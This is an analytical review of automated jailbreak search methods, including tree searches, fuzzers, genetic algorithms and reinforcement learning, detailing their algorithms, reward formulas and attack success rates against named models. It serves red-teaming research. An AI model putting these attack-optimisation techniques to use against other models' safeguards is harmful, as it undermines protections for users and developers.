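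The unbranched version was therefore a weak baseline. A better test of branching compares PAIR, which has neither branching nor a topic check, with the version that lacks only the topic check. PAIR succeeded on 44% of the same requests with a mean of 47.1 queries. The branching version succeeded on 28 points more, a gap of about three standard errors, with a similar mean number of queries. The comparison is still imperfect, since PAIR's searches seem to have stopped at 60 queries and the trees could run longer.

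### Sharing between branches

In TAP, a useful discovery on one branch has no effect on the others. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (GAP; Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) shares discoveries across branches. It collects the histories of all the paths in the tree, sorts them by their highest score and shows the attacker the top entries whenever it writes a new prompt. Each new prompt can then draw on several branches, which makes the structure a graph instead of a tree. GAP also carries this shared record over from one request to the next.

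The GAP experiments used b = 5, w = 3 and d = 5 on AdvBench Subset, the same 50 requests as in the ablation above. GAP-V uses the same attacker model as TAP, and GAP-M uses a much larger one.

| Method | Attacker | GPT-3.5 | Gemma-9B | Qwen-7B | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Vicuna-13B | 78% | 74% | 96% | 19.1 |
| GAP-V | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 96% | 96% | 10.8 |
| GAP-M | Mistral-123B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 7.1 |

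In the like-for-like comparison, average success rose from 82.7% with TAP to 94.7% with GAP-V, and queries fell by 43%. The paper's headline figure, a 20.8% relative increase in success, is for GAP-M, so it includes the effect of a stronger attacker. The averages in the paper's table give a slightly smaller increase of 19.3%.

It isn't clear how much of GAP-V's advantage comes from sharing between branches. Its attacker keeps a record of prompts that worked on earlier requests, while TAP starts each request without one. This helps when testing many requests but may not help with a single one. In the published pseudocode, the attacker also drafts five prompts for a leaf and adds only the most promising one to the graph, which would save queries even without sharing. An experiment that cleared the record between requests would help separate these effects.

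### Trees of conversations

In PAIR, TAP and GAP, each prompt starts a new conversation with the target. A tree search can also branch within a conversation. Each node is then the conversation so far, and each child adds one more message and the target's reply. Because a child builds on the target's earlier answers as well as the attacker's wording, its last message may not work on its own.

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) describes a search of this kind, in which each conversation lasts at most five turns. A judge scores each reply from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance, and the program adds up the scores along each conversation. It keeps the conversations with the highest totals and drops those with little or no compliance. The attacker builds on anything the target has partly given away, in that conversation or on another branch. Zhou and Arel credit the idea, experiments and writing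 to an AI system called Zochi, with human experts checking the results.

Zhou and Arel compared Tempest with two methods that follow one conversation at a time. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, while GOAT uses an attacker model that chooses among known techniques during the conversation. These are the results for GPT-4 on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench.

| Method | Attempts | ASR | Queries |
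|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 1 | 31.7% | 6 |
| Crescendo | 10 | 70.9% | 60 |
| GOAT | 1 | 46.6% | 6 |
| GOAT | 10 | 87.9% | 60 |
| Tempest | 1 | 97.0% | 48.2 |

The query counts aren't strictly comparable, because 60 is the full allowance for ten attempts and 48.2 is the average for a successful Tempest search. The paper also compares Tempest's 97% with 36% for TAP on GPT-4 Turbo, but the TAP figure comes from a different set of requests.

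Tempest succeeded on 41% of requests with one branch and 97% with five. Much of that rise could come from having five chances instead of one. By the same reasoning as for PAIR, five independent conversations, each with a 41% success rate, could succeed on at most 93% of requests (1 − 0.59⁵). GOAT's ten attempts fell well short of their ceiling of 99.8%, so Tempest's tree probably did better than restarting would have, but by much less than the full rise from 41% to 97%.

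In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran the method on ten newer models with up to six branches and five turns. It succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests for six of the models and 42% to 78% for the other four. The lowest rate, 42%, was for Kimi K2 with extended reasoning, while the rate for the same architecture without it was 97%. DeepSeek V3.1 served as both attacker and main judge, and its verdicts matched those of an independent classifier on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations. In most of the mismatches, only DeepSeek had marked the conversation as harmful, so the true success rates may be somewhat lower.

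### Which prompts are worth keeping

TAP's last step is based on the assumptions that a failed prompt's score predicts whether its descendants will succeed and that a low-scoring prompt isn't worth another try.

Mehrotra and colleagues also ran TAP with a judge that returned only success or failure. All failed prompts then tied, so the choice of survivors was arbitrary. The success rate was 86% with 23.4 queries, compared with 84% and 22.5 for the 10-point scale, so the finer scores made no visible difference. But this is a weak test of the ranking, because it can't discard anything until the end of the second round, and many searches had probably succeeded by then.

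Correctly recognising a successful jailbreak matters much more. TAP's success rate against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 4% when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-3.5 wrongly declared jailbreaks, so the searches stopped after an average of 4.4 queries.

Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, separated the effect of branching from the effect of ranking. They searched for behaviours such as sycophancy and blackmail in three sizes of the open model Gemma 3. At each turn, their program kept four conversations and tried two continuations of each. They compared the program with Petri, an auditing tool that follows one conversation at a time and can roll it back, and gave both the same number of tokens.

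When the program chose the four survivors at random, the highest judge score in an audit (on a scale from 0 to 1) still beat Petri's by 0.24 on the smallest target model and by 0.15 on the other two. Ranking conversations with a probe, a simple predictor that reads the target's activations, added another 0.06 to 0.10. A large model asked to forecast each conversation did about as well as the probe on the two smaller targets, but its gain on the largest was within the margin of error. Most of the improvement therefore came from branching. The rankings that helped were also based on predicting the rest of the conversation, whereas TAP's judge rates only the latest response.

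*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) describes DialTree, a program that grows trees of conversations to train an attacker. It removes malformed and off-topic branches, then keeps a random selection of the rest instead of ranking them by score. Across three open targets, training with trees raised the attacker's success rate by an average of 9.8 points over training with separate conversations. Leaving out the topic check lowered the success rate by about 7 points, and leaving out both checks lowered it by 25. These figures measure what an attacker learns from a tree, so they aren't directly comparable with TAP's, but here too the topic check was useful without any ranking.

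*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests partial scores most directly. Its method, R³, follows one conversation and keeps a turn only if its risk score, from 0 to 100, is higher than the best so far. Otherwise, the program removes the turn and tries again. The team used logs of these conversations to check whether higher scores led to later success.

On HarmBench requests, conversations that had scored above the 0–20 range were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but further increases made little difference. The score ranked a turn that led to success above one that didn't 59–70% of the time on HarmBench, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on a second set of tasks. Conversations that reached the 80–100 range without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked at 40–60. This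 reversal may be partly due to the method's own rule, since almost nothing can beat a score already near the top.

If single prompts behave the same way, it makes sense for TAP to drop flat refusals when something better is available, but there is little reason to keep a prompt that scores 8 over one that scores 5. The second assumption, that weak parents aren't worth keeping, would then hold only for the lowest scores.

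Other searches score a branch by its later results. *RedTreez*, the tree search in *RedTWIZ* (2025), passes success rates up to parent nodes and prunes subtrees that do badly. *LLaVAShield* (2025) applies Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a position's value by simulating what follows, to conversations that include images. The search continues a new branch for several turns and credits the final score to every node on the path. A weak opening can therefore receive a high value, although the extra turns use more queries.

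A rejected prompt can also be useful even if no later prompts branch from it. R³ removes a rejected turn from the target's conversation but keeps a note for the attacker of what was tried and why it failed. Novikova and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the method, with up to five runs per request. The full method succeeded on 51.1% of requests. Without a record of rejected turns, the rate fell to 36.1%, close to the 35.6% with no rejection at all. Giving the attacker the judge's explanation of each failure brought the rate back up to 48.3%. When TAP deletes a leaf, it also deletes that leaf's latest response, so the surviving branches can't use it. GAP's shared record doesn't make up for this loss, because it favours the highest-scoring attempts.

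## How do fuzzers and genetic algorithms breed prompts?

PAIR and TAP write each prompt for a specific request. GPTFuzzer's templates fit any request, so the program can test one mutated template on a hundred requests and reuse successful templates on new ones.

Yu and colleagues started with 77 templates that people had written by hand, after converting the multi-turn ones to fit into a single message. In each round, the program picks a template and has ChatGPT change it with one of five operators:

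- **Generate** writes a new template in the same style but with a different scenario.
- **Crossover** merges two templates into one.
- **Expand** adds new text to the beginning, because ChatGPT often failed to insert text in the middle when asked.
- **Shorten** condenses the template.
- **Rephrase** rewords it while keeping the meaning.

The program chooses the operator at random, and because ChatGPT runs at a sampling temperature of 1, the same operator can turn one parent into many different children. All five operators together worked better than any one alone.

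A fuzzer produces many responses, so it needs a fast judge. Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 responses by hand and trained a small classifier on most of them. On the rest, the classifier matched the human labels 96% of the time and took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 matched them 92% of the time and took almost an hour and a half.

### One template, a hundred requests

Against Llama-2-7B, GPTFuzzer tested each new template on 100 requests, so a budget of 50,000 queries covered 500 templates. The reward r was the share of those requests on which the template succeeded, and any template with a reward above zero was added to the pool. The search can therefore measure partial success even though the judge labels each response only as a success or a failure. A template that works on three requests in 100 isn't much use to an attacker, but mutating it may produce better ones. Testing each template on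 many requests also reduces calls to the attacker model, since GPTFuzzer makes one for every 100 queries and PAIR makes one for every query.

Yu and colleagues also ran GPTFuzzer on one request at a time, a setting in which it hardly breeds prompts. Each search ends with the first success, so no child joins the pool in time to become a parent. If each search starts from the original seeds, every template it tests is the child of a hand-written one. Every attempt before the last has a reward of zero, so the program has no basis for preferring one seed to another.

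### Choosing the next parent

With 100 requests per template, the program does have results to go on, and Yu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the next parent. Random choice and round-robin, which goes through the pool in order, both ignore past results. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule comes from research on gamblers who must divide their plays between the slot machine that has paid best and the ones they have barely tried. It picks the template with the highest score:

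> score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward, n is the number of times the program has selected it, N is the number of rounds so far and c is a constant. The first term favours templates with good results, and the second favours templates the program has rarely tried.

UCB can keep selecting a template because of its early success. Suppose that c is 0.1 and that, after 100 rounds, the program has selected template A 20 times with an average reward of 0.5, and template B once with a reward of 0.1. A scores about 0.57 and B about 0.31, so the program selects A again. B's bonus grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N. If A's average holds up, B won't overtake it for about nine million rounds, and the search lasts only 500. B's low reward may have been bad luck, but the program doesn't test B again. A larger constant prevents this (with c = 1, B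 would be next), but the program then spends more rounds on poor templates.

Yu and colleagues worry that the search may favor whole lineages too much, as well as single templates. UCB scores each template separately and ignores how often the search has used its relatives. Each successful child enters the pool with n = 0, which gives it the largest possible bonus. A family that succeeds early therefore adds more and more templates to the pool.

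### Searching the family tree

The fourth rule, MCTS-Explore, is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search in which families of templates compete. The tree has an artificial root, with the 77 hand-written templates as its children and their descendants below them.

To choose a parent, the program starts at the root and, at each level, moves to the child with the highest UCB-style score, where N is now the number of visits to the node above. A template's average includes its descendants' rewards, so a large family still has only one entry at the top level.

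As MCTS-Explore descends the tree, it has a fixed probability p of stopping at each template it reaches. The program mutates the template where it stops and tests the child. Ordinary tree search would continue down to a leaf, so a template would never be a parent again after its first successful child.

If the child succeeds on at least one request, the program reduces its reward according to the length of the path:

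> returned reward = max(r − α × path length, β)

It then uses this figure to update the average of every node on the path. A child that fails on all requests returns zero.

If α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and a child succeeds on 60% of requests, then r = 0.6. A path of length 3 consists of the root, a hand-written template and one of that template's children, which is the parent in this round. For this path, the program returns a reward of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. On a path of length 6, the subtraction leaves 0, so the program returns the minimum, 0.2. The same success adds less to the averages of a long lineage than to those of a short one, which encourages the search to go back and try other branches.

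With these values, the minimum means that a child at the end of a path of length 6 returns 0.2 whether it works on 1% or 80% of requests. The rule discourages deep searching, but it also discards most of the information about which deep templates are good.

### What better selection achieved

Yu and colleagues tested all four rules on Llama-2-7B. The table shows the share of the 100 requests for which the best template worked, and the share for which at least one of the best five worked.

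| Selection rule | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| Round-robin | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% |

The best hand-written template succeeded on 20% of requests, and the best five on 47%.

Both rules that use past results did far better than both that ignore them. MCTS-Explore's lead over UCB is much less certain. Its best template succeeded on five more requests than UCB's, but the paper gives only one figure per rule, for the best of several hundred templates, so one lucky template could change that figure by more than five points. Diagrams of the family trees confirm that UCB locked in on a few branches, while MCTS-Explore spread its effort more widely before concentrating. This test doesn't show that the lock-in hurt UCB's results much.

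GPTFuzzer's reward is more informative than TAP's score, which may explain why choosing parents by reward helps GPTFuzzer while finer scores made no visible difference in TAP. TAP's judge scores one response to one prompt, whereas GPTFuzzer's reward summarises 100 responses, and a template that works on many requests is more likely to have features worth passing on.

### From pools to generations

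GPTFuzzer adds templates one at a time and never removes any, whereas a genetic algorithm replaces most of its population at once. *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023) applied a standard genetic algorithm to jailbreaks, using only the target's text output.

A better-known early example is *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The program starts with one hand-written jailbreak prompt and has a language model reword it to create a varied population. A prompt's fitness is the log-probability that the target will begin its response with a fixed affirmative phrase, the same quantity that GCG optimises. Two prompts that both get refusals can therefore have very different scores. The program must read the target's token probabilities, so the method isn't black-box. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of attacks, classes AutoDAN as white-box and GPTFuzzer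 as black-box, and notes that searches of this kind need human-written seeds to narrow the space they explore.

In each generation, AutoDAN copies a fixed share of the highest-scoring prompts unchanged, a practice called elitism, so the best score never falls. It fills the remaining places with the children of parents drawn at random. A prompt's chance of being drawn is proportional to e^S, where S is its score, so a prompt that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be a parent. Crossover swaps sentences between two parents at several points, and then a language model mutates the result by rewording it.

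The main version of AutoDAN also evolves the choice of words. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, blended with the word's score from the previous round. High-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts. In the example Liu and colleagues plot, a version that recombined only sentences soon stopped improving, while the version that also evolved words kept improving.

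### Recombining ideas

Newer genetic algorithms recombine the ideas behind prompts. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a black-box search with a population of 24 prompts. After the judge has scored them, a small language model mutates selected parents. It also writes children that combine the techniques of two or three successful parents. The same model then criticises the children, and the program drops or revises the weak ones before they reach the target. The three best prompts survive each generation unchanged. GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN also use crossover, and in GPTFuzzer a language model does the merging. Alotaibi and Ahmed nevertheless list both as having no crossover, and present their own as the first in which a language model recombines several attack prompts.

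REPRO also uses a bandit rule to choose the type of mutation. It has a library of strategies, which began with 37 written by hand and grew to 58, and it gives each strategy a weight:

> w = 0.4 p̂ (1 + s̄) + 0.4 m + 0.2 √(ln N / n)

Here p̂ estimates the strategy's success rate from earlier results, s̄ is the average score of the prompts it produced, and m measures how closely the strategy matches the program's analysis of the latest failure. The last term is a bonus for rarely used strategies, similar to the one in UCB. The program chooses strategies at random, favoring those with higher weights.

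The main result is a 100% ASR on 36 models, with a median of 24 queries per request where the team had kept query counts. That median is little guide to how well evolution works, because 24 is the size of the first population and more than half of these searches ended before any breeding. Up to eight of the first 24 prompts could also be ones saved after succeeding on earlier requests. The searches could run until the judge accepted a response, so every false positive counted as a success.

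The harder requests need breeding. Each generation after the first takes 21 queries, because the three survivors already have scores. The longest recorded search used 5,589 queries.

A separate experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed is more informative because it started without saved prompts and limited each search to 100 rounds. They removed one component at a time and tested each version on 50 JailbreakBench requests.

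| Version | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full REPRO | 100% | 98% |
| No crossover | 90% | 90% |
| Random choice of strategy | 88% | 90% |
| No elitism | 90% | 94% |
| No analysis of refusals | 100% | 94% |

Crossover and learned strategy choice each seem to help with about one request in ten. The evidence is weak because each version was run only once and no single comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. A joint test of all five versions found a difference on GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.002), but not on Llama-3.3-70B (p = 0.30).

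The refusal analysis sorts each refusal into one of six types and recommends strategies for it. Removing this analysis had no clear effect on either model. Like the experiments on PAIR, this suggests that a search may gain little from studying why an attempt failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the analysis may matter more in longer searches.

### How much to change

A mutation must change a prompt enough to move the search away from its parents, but not so much that it loses what worked. The size of a change is hard to set when a language model rewrites free text. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) make it measurable by representing part of each prompt as a form with nine fields. Each field has at most 50 options, which allows up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Their program turns a completed form into text and tests it on models that reason in writing before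 they answer.

The mutation rate μ is the probability that the program refills a given field with a randomly chosen option. At a rate of 0.1, it refills about one field per child, and at 0.3 it refills nearly three. The rate starts at 0.1 and then depends on whether the last generation improved the best score:

> after an improvement: μ ← max(μ − 0.1, 0.1)
>
> otherwise: μ ← min(μ + 0.1, 0.3)

The program makes small changes while they are working and larger ones when progress stops, but it has little time to adapt because a search lasts at most three generations. According to the paper's text, the program waits for three generations without progress before raising the rate, so a search would end before it could use the higher rate.

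Li and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives on a Gemini 2.5 model.

| Mutation rate | ASR | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100% | 206 s |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 90% | 296 s |
| Decreasing on a set schedule | 90% | 289 s |
| Random in each generation | 88% | 562 s |

If the test used all 50 requests in the AdvBench subset, the adaptive rule succeeded on five more requests than the fixed rate did, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. The time saving was larger, about 30%.

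In another of the paper's experiments, the full method succeeded on 90% of requests to OpenAI's o1-mini. Cutting the search to one generation lowered this to 80%, but removing only the adaptive rate lowered it to 60%. A search that keeps its best prompt shouldn't do worse with several generations than with one, whatever its mutation rate. Chance or some unreported difference between the runs must account for part of the gap, so the 30-point drop isn't a reliable measure of what the adaptive rate contributes.

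### Learning which mutation to use

REPRO learns which strategies work by keeping a running tally. In *When LLM Meets DRL* (2024), Chen, Nie and colleagues had earlier used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. They argued that genetic methods waste queries by picking mutations at random. *RL-JACK* (2024), from the same month, makes the same criticism and adds that the available mutations are too simple and too similar.

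RLbreaker keeps GPTFuzzer's five operators but trains a small network to choose among them. The network receives a numerical summary of the current prompt and outputs a probability for each operator. A language model applies the chosen operator, the target responds, and the program calculates a reward. This repeats for up to five steps, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The network's input doesn't include the target's response, so it learns which operators suit which prompts only through the rewards.

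The reward is also designed to prevent drift. Before training, a model without safety training answers each request, and its answer serves as a reference. RLbreaker converts the target's response u and the reference answer û into vectors Φ(u) and Φ(û), and measures the angle between them:

> reward = Φ(u) · Φ(û) / (‖Φ(u)‖ ‖Φ(û)‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A harmful response to some other question should score low, whereas a classifier that checks only for harmful content would accept it. The reward also scores some failures higher than others, so the network can start learning before the first jailbreak. It is only a proxy, since a vague answer can resemble a detailed one on the same topic. For its final results, the team had GPT-4 decide whether the target had answered the request.

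Chen, Nie and colleagues report that RLbreaker was more effective on six models than earlier attacks, including GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN and PAIR. Better operator choice may not be the only reason, because RLbreaker also has better seeds: it starts each new request from templates produced during training.

Choosing well among five operators can also improve efficiency only so much. If only one operator would help at a given point, random choice picks it one time in five, so a perfect choice makes that step at most five times as efficient. These gains multiply only when success depends on using several operators in a particular order. Even with the right operator, much of the result depends on chance, because the language model that applies it can write many different children.

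Later systems such as DialTree and GPT-Red use reinforcement learning to train the attacker model itself, which then writes whole messages and can choose from far more than five actions. Other later systems, including REPRO, keep learned selection but replace the neural network with simpler bandit rules.

### Breeding methods instead of prompts

Each GPTFuzzer template is a simple method for turning any request into a prompt. A program can do the same with more steps and produce a different prompt each time it runs. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to evolve such programs.

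*Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoSynth, which divides the work among several AI agents. One studies the target and proposes a general approach, another writes code to implement it, and a third runs the code and manages the conversation with the target. If the attack fails, a coordinator decides whether to change the approach or the code. If the coordinator chooses the code, the second agent revises it using the judge's score and the target's response.

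Despite its name, this loop is more like PAIR than like a genetic algorithm. The agent produces each version of a program by rewriting a single parent in response to feedback, without crossover. Unlike PAIR, it revises a program that writes prompts rather than a prompt itself, so two prompts from the same program may share hardly any words, and each revision affects every prompt the program writes afterwards.

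EvoSynth succeeded on an average of 95.9% of HarmBench requests across seven models, with at most 180 queries per request. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 85.7%, with a query limit at least as high. The gap was widest on Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, where EvoSynth reached 85.5% and the best alternative 52.5%. These limits count only queries to the target model. EvoSynth's programs can also call other language models, so equal query limits don't mean equal computation.

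Replacing the agent that writes the programs with a simpler alternative lowered the average to 68.1%, close to PAIR's 65.0% in the same tests. Replacing any one of the other agents lowered it by 5 to 11 points. Most of EvoSynth's advantage therefore comes from writing code, though this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having programs at all from the benefit of revising them. The lineages are usually short, since about 90% of sessions succeeded within six revisions.

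EvoSynth also has to choose which of its programs to use. The team began with a reinforcement learning method that plans several steps ahead, but most searches were too short for it to learn reliably, so they replaced it with a bandit algorithm that treats each attempt as a single decision. RLbreaker's approach needs long searches in which early choices affect later ones, so it learns little from a search that succeeds after a few attempts.

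Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Jailbreaks*, apply a full genetic algorithm to attack methods. In their system, EvoJail, each member of the population consists of a written description and two short functions, one that disguises a request and one that restores it. A language model writes new members by mutation and crossover. The program selects members that succeed often and draw fluent responses from the target, and it keeps some that balance these two aims differently.

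Code breaks more easily than prose, so EvoJail includes a repair step. It checks that the second function exactly reverses the first. If it doesn't, the language model tries to fix them. This guards against drift more strictly than TAP's topic check, because a program can verify that the original request comes back word for word, while TAP relies on a language model's rating. However, after a fixed number of failed repairs, the published algorithm accepts the pair anyway.

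## What do descendants inherit from their parents, and what do they lose?

Every search that builds on its best prompts relies on the assumption that successful prompts tend to produce successful children. Evidence of this inheritance would be that the child of a successful parent succeeds more often than a comparable prompt without such a parent. A 40% success rate for the child isn't enough to prove it, because an unrelated prompt might have done just as well.

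### Measuring inheritance

A comparable prompt comes from the same attacker and faces the same target, judge and request. Using the same request matters because requests differ so much in difficulty. Suppose half the requests in a test are easy and any prompt succeeds on them 80% of the time, while the other half are hard and any prompt succeeds on them 5% of the time. Even if children inherit nothing from their parents, the children of successful parents will succeed 76% of the time and the children of failed parents only 18%, because nearly all the successful parents had easy requests.

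Let p be the parent's success rate, c the child's, and b the rate of a comparable prompt without a successful parent. The child keeps this share of its parent's advantage:

> share kept = (c − b) / (p − b)

Suppose a parent prompt succeeds 60% of the time, its child 40% and an unrelated prompt 10%. The child is worse than its parent, but it has kept 30 points of the parent's 50-point advantage over the unrelated prompt, or 60%.

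Biologists have a similar measurement problem. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) treats the parent as a natural control for its mutated offspring, since the two share an environment and all their genes except the mutated ones. The difference in their fitness estimates the effect of the mutation. This comparison is easier with prompts, because a researcher can resend the unchanged parent as often as necessary. The comparison measures what the mutation gained or lost, but measuring inheritance also requires b, which few researchers report.

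### Parents that had never worked

Yu and colleagues came close to this test with GPTFuzzer. All 77 hand-written templates had failed against Llama-2-7B for 46 of their 100 requests. They searched for a jailbreak for each of these 46, with at most 500 queries each, and repeated the experiment with four sets of seeds. In a separate test, they used each set to start a search for templates that work on many requests, with 50,000 queries in total.

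| Seeds | Resistant requests jailbroken | Mean queries | Best template, long search | Best five, long search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five best | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

With the five best seeds, about one query in 22 succeeded. With the seeds that had never worked, roughly one in 800 to 950 did, depending on whether the reported mean includes the failed searches. The same attacker used the same requests and mutation operators for both sets, so a gap this large is strong evidence of inheritance.

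The five best seeds had also failed on all 46 of these requests, and their ranking came from their results on other requests. Those results predicted how well their children would do on these 46. The children must therefore have inherited something general, and a parent's failure on one request is weak evidence of how its children will do on it.

The 21 successes from seeds that had never worked are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that these seeds contain basic jailbreaking techniques that were too weak to succeed, or that Llama-2's training had specifically covered, and that mutation strengthened them. If so, a seed that fails can still pass on a useful technique to its descendants.

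But 500 varied attempts might have succeeded on many of these requests regardless of the seeds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to the same model 100 times each without changing the wording. One judge, a language model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, recorded no successes with one attempt per request, but at least one success on 50% of the requests after 100 attempts. Yu and colleagues' failed seeds reached 46% with up to five times as many queries.

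These two figures aren't strictly comparable. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, the judges were different, and some of the responses that Nguyen and colleagues collected were incoherent. If Yu and colleagues also removed the randomness from the target's output, as they did when testing the seeds, then resending an unchanged prompt would have produced the same response. Still, the comparison shows why a latent effect needs a control. One could mutate ordinary templates with no jailbreaking content and give them the same 500 queries.

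The long searches provide better evidence. Starting from failed seeds, GPTFuzzer produced one template that worked on 53% of requests. Repeated attempts can't explain that result, because the template was tried only once on each request. Against ChatGPT, three failed seeds led to a template that worked on all 100 requests. Only one of the 77 seeds had never worked against Vicuna-7B, and that seed's best descendant succeeded on about 40% of requests. Failed seeds can clearly have strong descendants, but it is unclear whether the strength was latent in the seed or came from the attacker, which had hundreds of chances to add something new.

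Starting from good seeds mostly saved time, and the choice of seeds made little difference by the end of the long searches. The best template descended from the five best seeds worked on 57% of requests, only four percentage points more than the best one descended from seeds that had failed. Seeds that had worked at least once did worse than either group, so differences of this size are probably due to chance.

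Yu and colleagues also tried rewriting without feedback, following an earlier method called Masterkey. ChatGPT reworded the best hand-written template five times, and the rewrites performed about as well as the hand-written templates on a range of models. Yu and colleagues regard this as a poor result because the rewrites were no improvement, but it suggests that a reworded template keeps most of its effect. The comparison is loose, however, because it sets five versions of one template against five different templates.

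### Which changes keep the most

To see what each mutation operator contributes, Yu and colleagues repeated the long search on Llama-2-7B with one operator at a time.

| Operator | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 47% | 72% |
| Expand | 39% | 65% |
| Generate | 37% | 55% |
| Rephrase | 32% | 59% |
| Shorten | 23% | 49% |
| All five | 60% | 87% |

The best hand-written template succeeded on 20% of requests, so shortening alone barely improved on the seeds, possibly because each cut risks removing the part that worked and a template can only be cut so many times. Crossover can draw on two parents, and expand leaves the parent's text intact. But the amount of text kept can't fully explain the difference, because the generate operator keeps only the parent's style and did about as well as expand.

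These figures are also the best results from about 500 templates, so an operator that usually makes templates worse but occasionally improves one greatly could rank far above one that reliably preserves the parent's effect. The ranking shows which operators help a search find a good template. Finding out which ones preserve the most would require an average over all children.

Shelar and Desell (2025) report such averages in *ToxSearch*. Their genetic algorithm searches for questions that make a model give toxic answers. Google's Perspective API automatically scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how rude or disrespectful it is. Llama 3.1 8B was both attacker and target. Over ten runs, Shelar and Desell recorded how often each of 12 operators produced a usable question, how often that question joined the top-scoring "elite" group, and how its score compared with its parent's. The table shows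 eight of the operators.

| Operator | Unusable children | Elite share of usable children | Mean change from parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with an antonym | 5% | 6.8% | −0.06 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 13% | 7.0% | −0.06 |
| Translate to Hindi and back | 20% | 5.5% | −0.08 |
| Mask a word and fill the gap | 28% | 8.3% | −0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 5.1% | −0.07 |
| Change the style | 41% | 4.1% | −0.07 |
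| Write from top-scoring examples | 44% | 15.0% | −0.18 |
| Add typing errors | 54% | 6.4% | −0.07 |

Shelar and Desell conclude that small word changes are the most dependable, while whole rewrites vary more and draw more refusals. The table supports only part of this. Most of the word-level operators produced fewer unusable children, but a child was unusable when the attacker refused to write the question or didn't follow instructions. The refusals therefore came mostly from the attacker and are weak evidence about the target's defences. Score changes also varied by nearly the same amount for all 12 operators, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.13.

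Of the 66 pairs of operators, 34 differed significantly in how many unusable children they produced, but only one differed significantly in how often children joined the elite. A more cooperative attacker might therefore remove most of the advantage of small changes. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) found in a small test that the best operator can also depend on the task.

Toxicity is also different from compliance. A model can score low while politely giving dangerous instructions, or score high by insulting someone without giving any information. These results are about how prompts inherit a tendency to draw rude answers, and applying them to the ability to get past refusals assumes that this ability is inherited in the same way.

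### Why chosen parents look better than they are

Children in ToxSearch scored lower than their parents, on average, with every operator. Damage from mutation does not explain this well, because a full paraphrase should then do more damage than a single new word, and the average losses from the two were almost equal. The large loss for writing from examples is partly an artefact, because Shelar and Desell compared those children with the best of ten parents.

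A more likely reason for much of the drop is that luck inflated the parents' scores. Shelar and Desell scored each prompt only once, and the target's answers varied from one attempt to the next. Selecting the highest scorers therefore favours lucky prompts as well as good ones, and the children don't inherit that luck.

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Of 100 prompts, 10 succeed 60% of the time and 90 succeed 10% of the time. The program tries each prompt once and keeps those that succeed. On average, it keeps 6 of the good prompts and 9 of the poor ones, 15 in all. Their true average success rate is

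> (6 × 60% + 9 × 10%) / 15 = 30%

All 15 of these parents have a recorded success rate of 100%. If the program now tests exact copies of them, the copies succeed 30% of the time. The copies appear to have lost most of their parents' effect, even though their wording is identical.

The same error distorts the measure of inheritance. We can set b to 15%, the average success rate of all 100 prompts. Using the parents' recorded rate of 100%, the copies appear to have kept (30 − 15) / (100 − 15), or 18%, of the parents' advantage. If the researcher tests the chosen parents again, their rate is also about 30%, and the share kept is correctly calculated as 100%.

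Testing each prompt more than once before selecting also helps. If a prompt has to succeed twice in a row, the survivors have an average true success rate of 50%. This takes more queries and rejects more of the good prompts. Even the single trial discarded 4 of the 10 good prompts by chance. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) makes the same point about safety testing, where a single response can make a harmful prompt look harmless. Some failed parents with successful children may therefore have been good prompts that failed by chance.

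Real jailbreak prompts are about this unreliable. Hughes and colleagues found that successful Best-of-N text prompts worked again 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% to 46% depending on the model. When they set the temperature to 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. A single trial is therefore much more informative at temperature 0, although it tests the prompt under conditions that ordinary users may not have.

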